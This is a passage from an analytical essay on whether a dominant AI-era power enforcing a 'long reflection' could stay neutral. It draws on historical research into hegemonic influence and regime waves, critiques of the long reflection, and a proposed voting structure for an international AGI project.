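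The article's supplement, *Robustness Checks*, reports a coefficient of 2.56 in the basic model. If power shares run from 0 to 1, as the size of the coefficients implies, a jump of 10 percentage points in America's share in one year goes with a rise of about 0.26 points in the average country's score. That is very little for one country, but across 80 countries it adds up to one complete change from dictatorship to full democracy, and regime changes do tend to be large and happen in a few countries.

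In another version of the model, which includes each country's score from the year before, the same jump is associated with an initial gain of only 0.10 points. That gain fades by about 5% a year, so half is gone after 14 years. The estimates for America stay statistically significant in most versions, including five of the six that measure power by GDP.

Gunitsky ran similar models for the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. Democracy scores fell as the Soviet share of power rose, about four times as steeply as they rose with America's share. The German result is less secure because it rests on only about 520 observations. It isn't significant in the yearly model, but it becomes significant when Gunitsky averages the change in power over five years. The supplement reports that result as significant at the 1% level, but the estimate is 2.5 times its standard error, which falls just short of that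 level on the usual two-sided test.

Gunitsky proposes three ways a shock could produce such a wave: coercion, inducement and emulation. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019) discusses the book's main example of each.

Coercion means that a power imposes a regime on another country soon after gaining the means to do so. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe in the late 1940s. Gunitsky thinks a great war helps a power do this because it temporarily makes other countries easier to occupy and makes occupation seem more legitimate. When the Soviet government stopped threatening to intervene in the late 1980s, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell.

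A rising power can induce other countries to adopt its institutions through trade, aid and patronage, which it can expand quickly. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Western European countries exceptionally large amounts of aid, and in return they embraced democracy and rejected communism.

Emulation requires no action by the rising power. People abroad can't easily tell which political system works best, so they take a country's sudden success as evidence for its system. After the First World War, many European reformers copied American democracy because the United States had done surprisingly well, although its government was mostly unwilling to promote democracy directly. In the 1930s, Germany's quick recovery from the Depression gave fascism similar prestige at the expense of the American system, which many people blamed for the crash.

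### Doubts about the waves

One of the book's reviewers, David Edelstein, asked whether domestic reforms might cause hegemonic shocks as well as result from them. The end of the Cold War is the obvious case, since the Soviet Union fell apart partly for internal reasons. Kyle Lascurettes, the other reviewer, checked the power index that Gunitsky uses and found that the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States in the mid-1980s. Its score dropped most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after it had let its Eastern European allies go. By this measure, reform spread before the main loss of power and helped to cause it.

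Gunitsky replied that he is happy to accept Soviet domestic reform as the cause of the shock, because he wants to explain the shock's effect on other countries. That answers Edelstein but only partly answers Lascurettes. The fall of Eastern Europe's governments is part of the outcome Gunitsky is trying to explain, and if it also weakened the Soviet Union, then the outcome helped cause the shock. The cases that followed wars have less of this problem.

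Both reviewers also wondered what counts as a shock. Germany never overtook the United States in the 1930s, so its rise was largely one of reputation, though Lascurettes found the evidence for that reputation convincing. Edelstein pointed out that shocks are easy to recognise only afterwards. A theory would be circular if it identified shocks by the waves that followed them. Gunitsky avoids this by measuring power separately, but his measure fits the Soviet case badly. In his reply he conceded that the causes and character of a shock affect the wave that follows, and that his argument won't apply to a century without sudden crises among the great powers.

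Other researchers disagree about how much great powers can influence regime change. Weyland, who studies how democracy and authoritarianism spread in Europe and Latin America, questions claims by Gunitsky and others that great powers can bring about regime change in weaker countries. By contrast, Schenoni and Mainwaring (2019), in *Hegemonía estadounidense y cambio de régimen en América Latina*, conclude that American support for democracy was consistent during the transitions that began in Latin America in 1978, and decisive in many of them. They also find that the importance of American influence has varied since 1945.

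Imposed institutions often fail to take hold. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) reports that foreign powers that overthrow a government rarely produce a democracy unless the country is already rich and fairly homogeneous and has had representative government before. Waves of democratization also recede, which Gunitsky attributes to autocrats who learn to resist, coalitions that fall apart once they have won, reformers who expected too much from a foreign example, and outside powers that lose interest.

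Not every democratic wave needs a dominant power. Gunitsky (2018), in *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective*, classified thirteen waves from more than two centuries and traced some of them to links between countries rather than to changes among the most powerful states. Groups A, B and C would therefore converge somewhat even if nobody enforced anything, and an observer could easily blame the enforcer for that convergence.

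### Elections, elites and universal principles

Dominant powers have often influenced other countries' decisions without changing those countries' institutions. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) to help one side win a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. The United States made 81 of these attempts. Together, the interventions took place in about one in nine competitive national elections. In Italy in 1948, for instance, the United States secretly funded the Christian Democrats and warned voters that American aid would stop if the Communists won.

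Levin estimated that an intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about 3 percentage points on average. In a two-party race this changes the margin by about 6 points, enough to reverse many close elections. He also argued that great powers intervene when they think a candidate seriously threatens their interests and when a local party is willing to accept their help. His cases are probably the best historical comparison for the deliberation, because the foreign power left the voting procedure in place and tried to change the result. The willing partner matters too, because if group A asked the enforcer for help, the enforcer could tell itself that it was only answering a request.

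Influence can last longer when it changes what leaders believe. In *Socialization and Hegemonic Power* (1990), John Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan argued that hegemons rule partly by getting the elites of other countries to adopt their norms. They expected this to happen mainly after wars and crises, when old ideas have been discredited and ruling coalitions have broken up, and to depend more on elites than on the general public. After the First World War, European crowds cheered President Woodrow Wilson, but the leaders who negotiated the peace rejected much of his programme. After the Second World War, European leaders came to accept an American design for open trade, in a version that left room for their welfare states.

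Ikenberry and Kupchan thought material pressure usually came before belief. Leaders change their policies because of a threat or reward and come to believe in the new policies later, partly because they have to justify them at home. Sincere agreement is therefore poor evidence that nobody steered the people who agree. Delegates from group A might accept a launch ban because they can't resist it, defend it to their own people for thirty years, and finally vote sincerely for Stay.

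A dominant power may sincerely believe that the principles it promotes are good for everyone. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian E. H. Carr argued that the principles strong nations present as universal tend to reflect their own interests, often without their noticing. His main example was free trade, which British writers of the 19th century believed benefited everyone. As the leading manufacturer, Britain had the most to sell and the least to fear from competition. People in countries still building their industries, such as Germany and the United States, were more likely to want tariffs. Carr made a similar point about peace, which is easier for nations to support when they are satisfied with what they have.

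A dominant power would have an equally convenient reason to like the long reflection, since it would freeze the world while that power was on top. The case for option value could still be correct. Free trade did benefit many countries, and Carr's argument is about why people believe a principle, not whether it is true. But an enforcer's confidence that its rules are good for everyone would be weak evidence that they are.

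Owen reached a similar view of his own country. In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, he writes that liberal states that promote human rights and free markets are redistributing power "whether they know it or not". Inside the target country, some people gain and others lose. Internationally, America gains because democracies tend to be reliable allies and trading partners. Owen thinks many of these policies are right, but he wants American officials to notice that the policies also extend American power, so that other countries' resistance doesn't surprise them.

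### Powers that interfered less

The most discussed counterexample is China's relationship with its neighbours before the 19th century. Under the tributary system, foreign rulers sent missions and gifts to the Chinese emperor and acknowledged his higher rank. In return they gained recognition and access to trade. As long as they accepted its superior status, China mostly let them run their own countries. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), the political scientist David Kang argued that this hierarchy kept the region remarkably peaceful. He counted only two major wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841: the Chinese invasion of Vietnam in 1407 and the Japanese invasion of Korea in 1592.

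Some historians and political scientists think Kang's picture is too kind. They point out that the Ming and Qing dynasties fought often on their northern and western frontiers, and that in the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghar state in Central Asia, a conquest Peter Perdue describes in *China Marches West* (2005). Kang recognises this violence but treats relations with the nomads separately, because they didn't share the Confucian culture that made the hierarchy acceptable to Korea and Vietnam. Yuan-kang Wang argued in *Harmony and War* (2011) that Chinese rulers expanded when they were strong and held back when they were weak, whatever Confucian teaching recommended. Even within Kang's group of four, the Ming annexed Vietnam for about twenty years and set up Chinese administration and schools there.

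These disputes affect how far China's conduct counts as restraint. If Kang is right, a dominant power can leave its neighbours alone for centuries when they grant it the status it wants. If Wang is right, China's neighbours owed much of their independence to the limits of Chinese power, and an AI hegemon might have no such limits.

The tributary order is less of an exception in its effects. Chinese institutions spread widely through a region that China mostly didn't govern, and much of this happened by imitation. Korea introduced civil service examinations on the Chinese model in 958, and Vietnam did so in 1075, after it had thrown off Chinese rule. Educated people in Korea, Vietnam and Japan read Chinese characters and studied the Confucian classics.

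Between the world wars, the United States did little to build or protect democracies in Europe, even though it had the world's strongest economy and its president had spoken of making the world safe for democracy. Lascurettes complained that Gunitsky's book offers no theory of why hegemons sometimes promote their own regimes and sometimes don't. Gunitsky replied that it roughly depends on how constrained the leading power is and how threatened it feels.

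| Period | Constraints on the United States | Threat from rivals | American conduct abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the First World War | Fairly strong in Europe | Low | Little promotion of its regime |
| After the Second World War | Weaker | High | Intensive engagement |
| After the Cold War | Weaker still | Low | Less appetite for imposing or rebuilding regimes |
| After the attacks of September 2001 | Weak | High | Unilateral imposition |

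Gunitsky offers this as a description, and four periods in one country's history can't establish much more. Gunitsky does agree with Owen that perceived threats matter a great deal. By this account, a power interferes least when it feels safe and faces others who can stop it.

Siroky and colleagues note that China has largely avoided military expeditions since 1979 and prefers economic tools. Gunitsky agrees that it has done little to export its system so far, but doubts that this will last, given the history of other rising powers. Lim and Ikenberry (2022), in *China and the Logic of Illiberal Hegemony*, think China's main interest in any world order is to preserve Communist Party rule, because parts of the existing order threaten that rule. They expect a Chinese-led order to have rules that are not illiberal in form but could still produce illiberal results.

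A rule against interfering in other countries' internal affairs treats democracies and dictatorships the same way, but it protects dictatorships more because they have more to fear from outside criticism. Under this rule, a powerful dictatorship can stay out of its neighbours' affairs and still make the world safer for its own kind of government.

### Whether the record applies to an unchallenged AI power

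If an AI project gained the kind of lead that MacAskill and Hadshar describe, and its government then enforced the restraint, no other state could threaten that government. Owen's theory suggests that it would have less reason to interfere, because it wouldn't need ideological allies to protect it from a rival. This is the best historical argument that an overwhelmingly strong enforcer might be more neutral than a moderately strong one.

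The argument has several weaknesses, one of which is that Owen's other condition, ideological dispute across borders, would be present throughout. In the quieter periods between his clusters, elites in different countries had largely stopped fighting over which type of regime was best. But humanity would hold a long reflection because it had not settled the equivalent question, and every country would contain supporters of Expand, Stay and Divide who might welcome outside help.

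A dominant power could also become insecure again before the deliberation ended, because it might not be safe once the restraint was over. If Expand wins, a settlement around another star might eventually outgrow it, and if Divide wins, it might have to accept borders it could otherwise have ignored. Its leaders would have most reason to worry as the final vote approached, when a small push would also have the largest effect. They might also fear their own citizens, as Owen's insecure rulers fear subversion at home.

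Haas also points out that when one ideology is clearly winning, its opponents become more frightened even as its supporters relax. After 1860 Britain's model of gradual reform was the most successful in Europe, and Russia's tsars hesitated for years to ally with republican France, despite strong military reasons, because they feared republican ideas would spread to Russia. Groups that expected to lose the deliberation might be just as nervous. If some of them tried to break the restraint, the enforcer would again see a threat.

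The attacks of September 2001 show how quickly a dominant power can abandon restraint. They barely changed the balance of power between states, yet in Gunitsky's account they ended a period of relative American restraint. An enforcer would employ thousands of people to look for secret AI projects and hidden launch sites, so its leaders would hear about threats every week, though some would be false alarms.

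Security may also free a power to act on its convictions. An essay in *Russia in Global Affairs* argues that states have little choice but to follow balance-of-power logic because no world government protects them, except in special cases where a country is exceptionally secure. In *The Great Delusion* (2018), John Mearsheimer applied this idea to the United States, arguing that without a rival after the Cold War, it was free to try to remake other countries as liberal democracies.

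The extended version of Owen's list offers some support for this. It contains 12 American cases from 1950 to 1989, or three per decade. For the 1990s, when the threat was lowest, it contains four: Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo. In three of these the United States promoted its own type of regime, which it had never done between 1950 and 1973. The numbers are tiny, and the operations of the 1990s were much smaller than the occupations of Germany and Japan. But American intervention continued after the Soviet threat ended, and the end of that threat seems to have let the United States choose causes it believed in.

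An unchallenged AI power might therefore have a weaker strategic motive but more freedom to act on its beliefs. Which matters more will probably depend on whether its leaders care strongly about the outcome. A government that believed that Stay would waste nearly all the value in the universe would have a motive that Owen's theory largely leaves out.

Gunitsky's theory is less reassuring. A project that went from a modest lead to dominance within a few years would produce the largest hegemonic shock in history. It could coerce other countries, and if it automated most of the economy, it could also offer them almost anything they wanted. Gunitsky's coefficients can't predict the size of the resulting wave, because they come from a handful of shocks in one century, all much smaller. The wave could be smaller if the takeover were bloodless, because the winner would lack the legitimacy that victory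 in a terrible war gave the Allies in 1945. A power that rose over several decades might cause no shock at all in Gunitsky's sense, so a slower transition would have some advantage.

Some of the old limits on dominant powers would also weaken if AI made administration and persuasion much cheaper. The failures that Monten and Downes describe arose partly because outsiders couldn't easily create the local conditions that democracy needs. Failure helps discourage a hegemon from trying again. With AI, an enforcer might fail less often and so become less cautious.

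Emulation is the part of the historical record that applies most easily to the enforcer, because it requires no motive or intention. Suppose the enforcer's leaders belong to group A but never mention it. Each decade, 5% of the people who support Stay or Divide switch to Expand because they associate it with the most successful society on Earth. After a century, support for Expand has risen from 33% to 60%. The enforcer would still satisfy neutrality of aim, and it could have treated all three plans alike, but it would have changed the result. Group A might also lose supporters because of its association with the enforcer. Haas reports that some reformers in the Middle East were reluctant to accept American aid because, they said, it would hurt their cause by forcing a choice between American-backed reform and nationalist feeling.

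People would be reasoning badly if they imitated the enforcer because it had succeeded in AI. That success is evidence about a country's engineers, its chip supply and perhaps its institutions, but it is almost no evidence about whether humanity should leave the solar system. Observers in the 1930s made the same kind of mistake when they drew conclusions about fascism from a few years of German economic growth, and a deliberation that runs for a century would give people plenty of time to repeat it.

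In ordinary politics, countries can copy a foreign system, find that it doesn't suit them and change again. Many of the democracies that followed the First World War had collapsed by 1939, and in Gunitsky's lagged model half the effect of a jump in American power disappears within 14 years. A vote for Expand couldn't be reversed in this way, because nobody could recall the ships. If the final vote took place ten years after the enforcer's rise, when its prestige was still high, a preference that would have faded within a generation could decide the matter permanently.

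## What the restraint forbids and when it ends

Before groups A, B and C start deliberating, somebody has to decide which actions to forbid, what people may keep doing, and how the restraint ends. Each choice helps some plans and hurts others, even if the enforcer applies the rules with perfect impartiality.

### Which actions to forbid

In *The Precipice*, Ord says humanity should be confident of the broad shape of its aims before taking any action that could lock in large parts of its future (quoted in Hanson 2021, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*). His examples extend well beyond starships to genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to adopt very different bodies. The list of forbidden actions could therefore be short or very long, and each prohibition would burden different people.

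| Forbidden action | Who loses from the delay | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Settling other stars | Group A, especially members who hoped to go themselves | Group B, which already lives as it wants |
| Building stronger AI | People whose plan needs it, and patients it might have cured | Whoever leads in AI when the ban begins |
| Extending lives or redesigning bodies | Old people, and anyone who wants a different body | Outlooks that appeal to people raised under the restraint |
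| Any change that would be very costly to undo | Young people, poor people and reformers | Whoever does well out of present arrangements |

Less obviously, the restraint affects who votes, whether it forbids life extension or allows it. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. If the restraint forbids life extension, almost every voter a century later will have grown up under it. If it allows life extension, many of today's adults will still be voting, and today's opinions will last longer.

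### What may continue

MacAskill would keep whatever looks extremely good on almost any moral view. His examples, in the interviews that MichaelA collected, are greater intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. He would have AI systems do moral philosophy and even create new moral experiences for people to learn from, while humans kept the final judgement. *For A Deep Reflection* says that Ord did not intend an exact proposal and that freezing progress for a thousand years isn't tenable anyway.

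If ordinary life continues, the groups won't stay the same size. If C's population grows by 1% a year while A's and B's stay level, C will go from a third of humanity to 57% after a century, and can then win any vote in which each person counts equally. A population cap would prevent this, but it would also take away a majority that C might have gained fairly. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people who saw a cap coming might rush to move before it took effect, like depositors in a bank run. Once a country reached its cap, migration would no longer show where people preferred to live, and MacAskill wanted free migration partly because it would show this.

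The same essay mainly argues that stasis would make people worse at thinking. False beliefs lead to failure in war, trade and engineering. Without these checks, ideas would spread because they are fun to hold, signal virtue or stigmatise people who disagree. An economy that didn't grow would also turn politics into a fight over fixed resources, with moral arguments used as weapons. The evidence for this is thin, mostly a comparison between universities and businesses and the example of Japan's long isolation, which the essay says produced no great advance. But if the argument is even partly right, the restraint would disadvantage some plans more than others. Suppose it allowed drawings of starships but no prototypes. Critics of Expand could then object that its engines were untested for as long as the ban lasted, while Stay would not face this objection because it needs no engines.

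A reader of the essay noticed that many people become dedicated altruists out of desperation about the state of the world. If humanity fixed its most urgent problems before reflecting, as the proposal assumes, fewer people would build their identities around an urgent cause, and this would affect the values they reached. The reader thought this effect was neither good nor bad in itself.

### How the period ends

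*Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord on the purpose of the reflection, which would ideally reach a final answer about the best future, either the true one or the one people would converge on under ideal reflection. If reason can't settle some disputes, humanity would look for the best way to reconcile the remaining views. In a note, Ord mentions deals that divide up the galaxies.

That fallback gives group C a reason to stop listening. Dividing the galaxies is close to Divide, so C can get most of what it wants by never being persuaded. If the restraint instead lasts until everyone agrees, group B has the same incentive, because each year of disagreement keeps humanity in one solar system for another year. If the restraint ends on a fixed date with no further vote, group A only has to wait. The rule for ending the deliberation therefore also determines who gains by refusing to take part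 in good faith.

Somebody also has to decide when enough people agree. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that the participants will be reflective people, who may conclude that anyone who still disagrees hasn't reflected properly. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time took no part.

### How a pause could become permanent

Hanson's objection to the coordination involved is one part of a longer argument that the restraint might never end. The argument has four steps.

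1. People's small local choices often move in the same direction. Within a few decades they add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive, even if it were possible in principle. Nobody chose to build whole societies around the car, for instance, but few countries could now afford to undo it.
2. This kind of change is normal, so preventing it for centuries would take coordination intrusive enough to deserve the name "world government".
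3. A regime that allowed only the changes needed for philosophical discussion would itself transform society. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to see it as ideal.
4. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the end. The regime might then continue forever.

The second step works only if the restraint has to stop slow, cumulative change. Some defenders reply that the enforcer could forbid only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson told one of them that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that hardly any choice except extinction is irreversible if one allows the cost to be high enough. But no amount of spending would bring back an interstellar probe, so at least one item on the list has a clear boundary. Ord guesses that security needs only the minimum of binding international rules, and he warns that a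 single world state could lock in bad values.

A short list of prohibitions doesn't address the third and fourth steps, because even a ban only on launches would gradually make staying at home feel normal. One reply to Hanson was that most of human history was static by modern standards, so people would adapt to stasis easily. Such adaptation would make the restraint easier to live with, but also more likely to become permanent.

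The two-plan example from the start shows roughly how likely a permanent pause has to be before waiting is a mistake. Choosing immediately was worth 50 and waiting was worth 90. If the pause has a probability *r* of never ending, and a permanent pause is worth nothing, waiting is worth 90(1 − *r*), which is better than choosing immediately as long as *r* is below 44%. If stasis also damaged people's thinking, so that they found the right plan only seven times in ten, the limit would fall to 29%. Group B would reject the calculation because a permanent pause is roughly its first choice.

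Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raised similar doubts a year before Hanson. He thought the reflection would require a global government or a hegemon, with authoritarian institutions to stop people from pursuing their own interests. He also doubted that anyone can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, or that a single best future exists. If humanity could keep up a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years, he asked, "why would we ever want to stop?" The EA Forum summary concludes from both critiques that it may make no sense to separate a stage that secures humanity from a later one that keeps its choices open, because the first already closes some off.

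Wei Dai feared that the restraint would end too soon. In *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019* (2019), he wrote that studying recent cultural change in the United States, virtue signalling and preference falsification (hiding one's real opinions under social pressure) had made him more pessimistic about plans to delay advanced AI, including the long reflection. He explained in the discussion that a society in something like China's Cultural Revolution might abandon the delay and build a superintelligence to lock in its values. Another participant replied that such upheavals usually fade and that longer trends, such as the end of slavery, then continue. Dai answered that technologies invented during the delay might keep an upheaval from fading. He still thought the long reflection might be worth pushing for, because the more direct routes looked so bad.

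Hanson's worry supports making the restraint easy to end, while Dai's supports making it hard. A rule that let a bare majority end the restraint would protect humanity from permanent stasis, but it would also let humanity commit itself to something irreversible in one feverish decade.

### What competition would choose instead

The main reply to these critics is that without a restraint, humanity might not choose its future at all. Assadi, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one decided that humanity should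 farm.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls the danger value erosion, in which competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have achieved. Assadi describes two ways it might happen. Digital minds that compete for work could evolve to be ever more productive, and might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them do their jobs. In space, settlers who spent resources on anything except copying themselves and claiming territory would gradually lose out to settlers who didn't.

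An unrestrained race could fill the galaxy with settlers who care about nothing that group A values. Some restraint might therefore serve A better than an immediate launch, even though the ban on launches seems to be aimed at A.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a technological advantage for defence so great that communities could ignore their competitors. If competition wins whenever all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

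P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each factor after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Assadi gives no estimates. Someone who thought each condition had a 40% chance would get 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, before allowing for extinction or a takeover by AI.

The argument shows that having no restraint also steers the outcome, but not that a restraint would be better. Assadi warns that a world government could become a tyranny, and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's point that "avoid all change" is an easier rule for a totalitarian regime to follow than one that requires judging which changes are dangerous. That is close to Hanson's fear. A temporary restraint might also only postpone the competition. Even a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have ruled for a tiny part of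 the time life on Earth has left.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* favors reflecting while the economy grows and humanity settles space. But Assadi points out that competition can change what people value, so by the time such a reflection ended, the people choosing might already have the values that had helped them compete. Hanson would rather have an unrestrained economy of copied human minds, which he described in *The Age of Em*, than an eternal long reflection, so part of his disagreement with Ord is about which futures are good.

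### The same votes with opposite results

Suppose the deliberation has run for a century and the question is now whether to end the ban on leaving the solar system. Voters favor expansion by 55% to 45%.

If 55% vote to end the ban and 45% vote to continue it, the ban stays under the rule "continue unless 80% vote to end" but ends under the rule "end unless 80% vote to continue". So whoever wrote the default, perhaps a hundred years earlier, decided the outcome.

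With an 80% threshold, the default decides the result whenever support for ending the ban is between 20% and 80%. With a two-thirds threshold, that range is about 33% to 67%. Under simple majority rule, the default matters only in a tie, but then 50.1% of the voters could commit humanity to expansion.

Repeated votes favor opponents of the ban, who need to win only once because ending it is irreversible. Suppose humanity votes every decade under "continue unless 80% vote to end", and each time there is an independent 5% chance that a temporary wave of enthusiasm takes support for ending the ban above 80%. The chance that the ban ends is then about 40% within a century and about 92% within five centuries. Whether Hanson or Dai should worry more therefore depends on whether opinion settles. A high threshold could make the ban permanent if opinion settles into approval of the static world, but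 even a high threshold eventually fails if opinion keeps swinging.

### Matolcsi's dates

In a 2026 essay written in a personal capacity, David Matolcsi of the European AI Office expects that one country or coalition will eventually have something like a worldwide monopoly on force. He wants it to stop developing more powerful AI at that point, with deadlines set before the pause begins. Because he sees some danger that such a world would stagnate, he suggests that AI scaling resume after 100 years. The first colonising ship would leave after 200 years unless 80% of the population voted against it.

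The ship sails with the 55–45 electorate, and it would sail even if 79% of humanity opposed it. That is a very strong default in favour of Expand, and if the ship could copy itself across the galaxy, one launch might be enough for Expand. Matolcsi offers the numbers only as an example and doesn't explain why he chose 80%.

Hanson's claim that people raised under a restraint come to approve of it does give a reason to tilt the rule this way. If he is right, the vote after 200 years will overstate how many people would have opposed expansion without the restraint. Suppose 45% would have opposed it, and two centuries at home raise that to 75%. Matolcsi's rule cancels the effect and the ship leaves. But the ship would also leave if the extra 30 points came from good arguments people had discovered in that time, rather than from habit. Choosing the size of the correction also brings back the baseline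 problem.

Distant dates would also give a new hegemon's prestige time to fade. If it faded as fast as the effect of American power does in Gunitsky's lagged model, less than 1% would remain after a century.

Elsewhere in the essay and in the discussion below it, Matolcsi leans toward waiting. He suggests that humanity might resume building superintelligence before the deadline if all the major powers agreed, which would give each of them a veto until then. He also says that if later generations never feel ready to build it, perhaps they shouldn't. He considers a rushed superintelligence more dangerous than stagnation. A deadline that forces a decision on AI after 100 years is hard to reconcile with that view unless the people alive at the time can extend it. In that case, the threshold for an extension matters as much as the date.

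### Whether any default is neutral

Some default rule has to apply while people disagree. Either it lets ships leave or it doesn't, so either group A or group B lives under something close to its preferred plan. The default therefore can't be neutral in its effects. The people who write it can only choose which way it tilts the result, by how much, and who knows about it beforehand.

A hegemon that could end the restraint whenever it liked would be tempted to do so when its favourite plan was ahead in the polls. Announcing a fixed end date a century in advance removes that opportunity, provided the hegemon keeps to it. But the date may arrive before anyone has worked out what to do. Every group would also spend the last decades preparing for the ban to lift, and those with the most rockets would start with an advantage.

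The groups could also agree on a default before they know whom it will favour. A, B and C would know which plan they prefer, but not how large each group will be in a century or what the technology will cost. Someone in that position would compare the two mistakes. Waiting too long loses very little by Ord's estimate, provided that humanity can still end the wait, whereas a mistaken launch is permanent. This favours "continue unless" with a threshold above one half, together with some protection against a pause that never ends. It would be a fair way to reach a rule, though group A could still complain that the rule treats its loss as the smaller one.

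Drawing lots between the two defaults would give each side an even chance. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for their starting places in the 1970s and then moved along one place every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best spots. They managed this without an outside enforcer. But humanity can't take turns deciding whether to settle the galaxy, and drawing lots would ignore the difference between 55% support and 79%.

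Separate rules for separate options look more promising than a single vote on whether to "end the reflection". Matolcsi would allow settlement of Mars fairly soon, and humanity could abandon a colony there with some losses. A simple majority might be enough to permit settlement, with a higher threshold for stronger AI and a still higher one for interstellar ships. One group could then no longer block every option by vetoing an end to the whole restraint. A ban on life extension could expire on its own schedule, so people who would die before the other restrictions ended wouldn't have to win over opponents of interstellar travel.

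These options affect one another, however. A vote for stronger AI could make a secret launch easier, and a Mars colony would create a population with its own reasons to favour Expand, so the order of the votes would matter. Stay also needs its own rules, because otherwise it wins without a vote. The groups could require an 80% vote for both a launch and a permanent ban on leaving the solar system. Neither A nor B could then make its plan final without persuading most of the others, although waiting would still suit B better.

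## Membership, agenda and bargaining power

An 80% threshold means little until someone decides who is counted. A dominant power that convened the deliberation would probably write at least the first draft of the membership list. It might also choose the order of the votes, and its strength would affect what everyone else could expect if the talks failed. Any of these could determine whether humanity chose Expand, Stay or Divide.

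### Who gets a vote

MacAskill and Hadshar favour a consortium of democracies for the first AGI project. Each member would have a fixed, weighted share of the votes, and the founding charter would expire after a set number of years. They argue that the danger of the project becoming a world government makes these features more attractive, but allow that other considerations could outweigh that danger. Their note isn't about a long reflection, but the board of such a project would be an obvious candidate for enforcer, and the countries on it would be the first considered for a place in whatever deliberation followed.

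Their most practical reason for leaving out most countries is that the United States would have to give up a great deal of power in a global democracy, so pressing for one might lead it to build AGI alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

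Another reason concerns moral diversity, which MacAskill and Hadshar value because it allows compromise and raises the chance that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. Neither arrangement represents future generations, animals or digital minds, who make up most of the beings with a stake in the outcome.

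The comparison is unconvincing because the extra people differ too much from the ones already included. A few hundred million people drawn at random from the world would hold nearly every outlook in roughly the right proportions, but the populations of rich democracies aren't a random sample. Muslims make up about a quarter of humanity but only 2 or 3% of the population of the countries that Forethought would choose as founders. An outlook on humanity's purpose that was common in Cairo and Jakarta but rare in Ohio could therefore have a billion supporters worldwide but almost no votes among the founders.

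In a draft treaty attached to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought lists those founders and their voting shares. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply things chipmakers can't do without. The list excludes China because the United States presumably wouldn't accept it, and Taiwan because leaving it out might persuade China to join later. Forethought calls the list "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making every decision.

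| Who holds equity in the project | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in (companies and individuals can't vote) | 23% |

Members vote in proportion to their equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision on their own. Major decisions include the rules the AI must follow, the release of models, the exclusion of would-be members, and whether an outside country is in good standing. Forethought wrote this list with AI development in mind, so the timetable for a debate about humanity's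 future would, by default, be an ordinary decision.

MacAskill and Hadshar support a coalition with a deliberately simple model. If the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and *n* leaders would have to work together to do it, the probability of an autocracy is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20% for one country and 0.16% for four. Under the draft treaty, *n* is one for ordinary decisions. For a major decision, a US leader who wanted an autocracy would need the support of at least five of the eight other founders. If every leader has the same independent 20% chance, the probability that the US leader and at least five of the others want an autocracy is about 0.2%.

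In a reply to MacAskill and Hadshar, Ebenezer Dukakis questioned whether democracies would fail independently. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so the same movement could win in several countries at once, as ideologies did in Owen's history. Suppose that one decade in ten brings an authoritarian wave, during which each leader has an 80% chance of wanting autocracy, and that the average over all decades is still 20%. The chance that four leaders want it at once is then about 4%, roughly 25 times the original figure, which assumed independence. Another commenter objected that elected officials have never had the opportunity to seize so much power so quickly.

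In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill gives a further reason for spreading power. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would still have them after reflecting. People with total power are also less likely to reflect well, because reflection tends to come from dealing with others. This is a good argument for a coalition, but it counts against giving one member 52% of the votes, because that member would seldom need to persuade anyone.

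### The outlooks each voting rule would strengthen

A country's weight could depend on its population, its investment or simply on its being a country, and each choice would help different outlooks.

| Rule | Outlooks that would gain |
|---|---|
| Only democracies vote | Those common in rich democracies |
| Votes follow investment | Those of countries that already profit from AI |
| Each country has one vote | Those popular in small states, probably including local self-rule |
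| Each person has one vote | Those whose followers have the most children or make the most copies of themselves |
| Votes stay fixed from the start | Those popular among the founders at the start |

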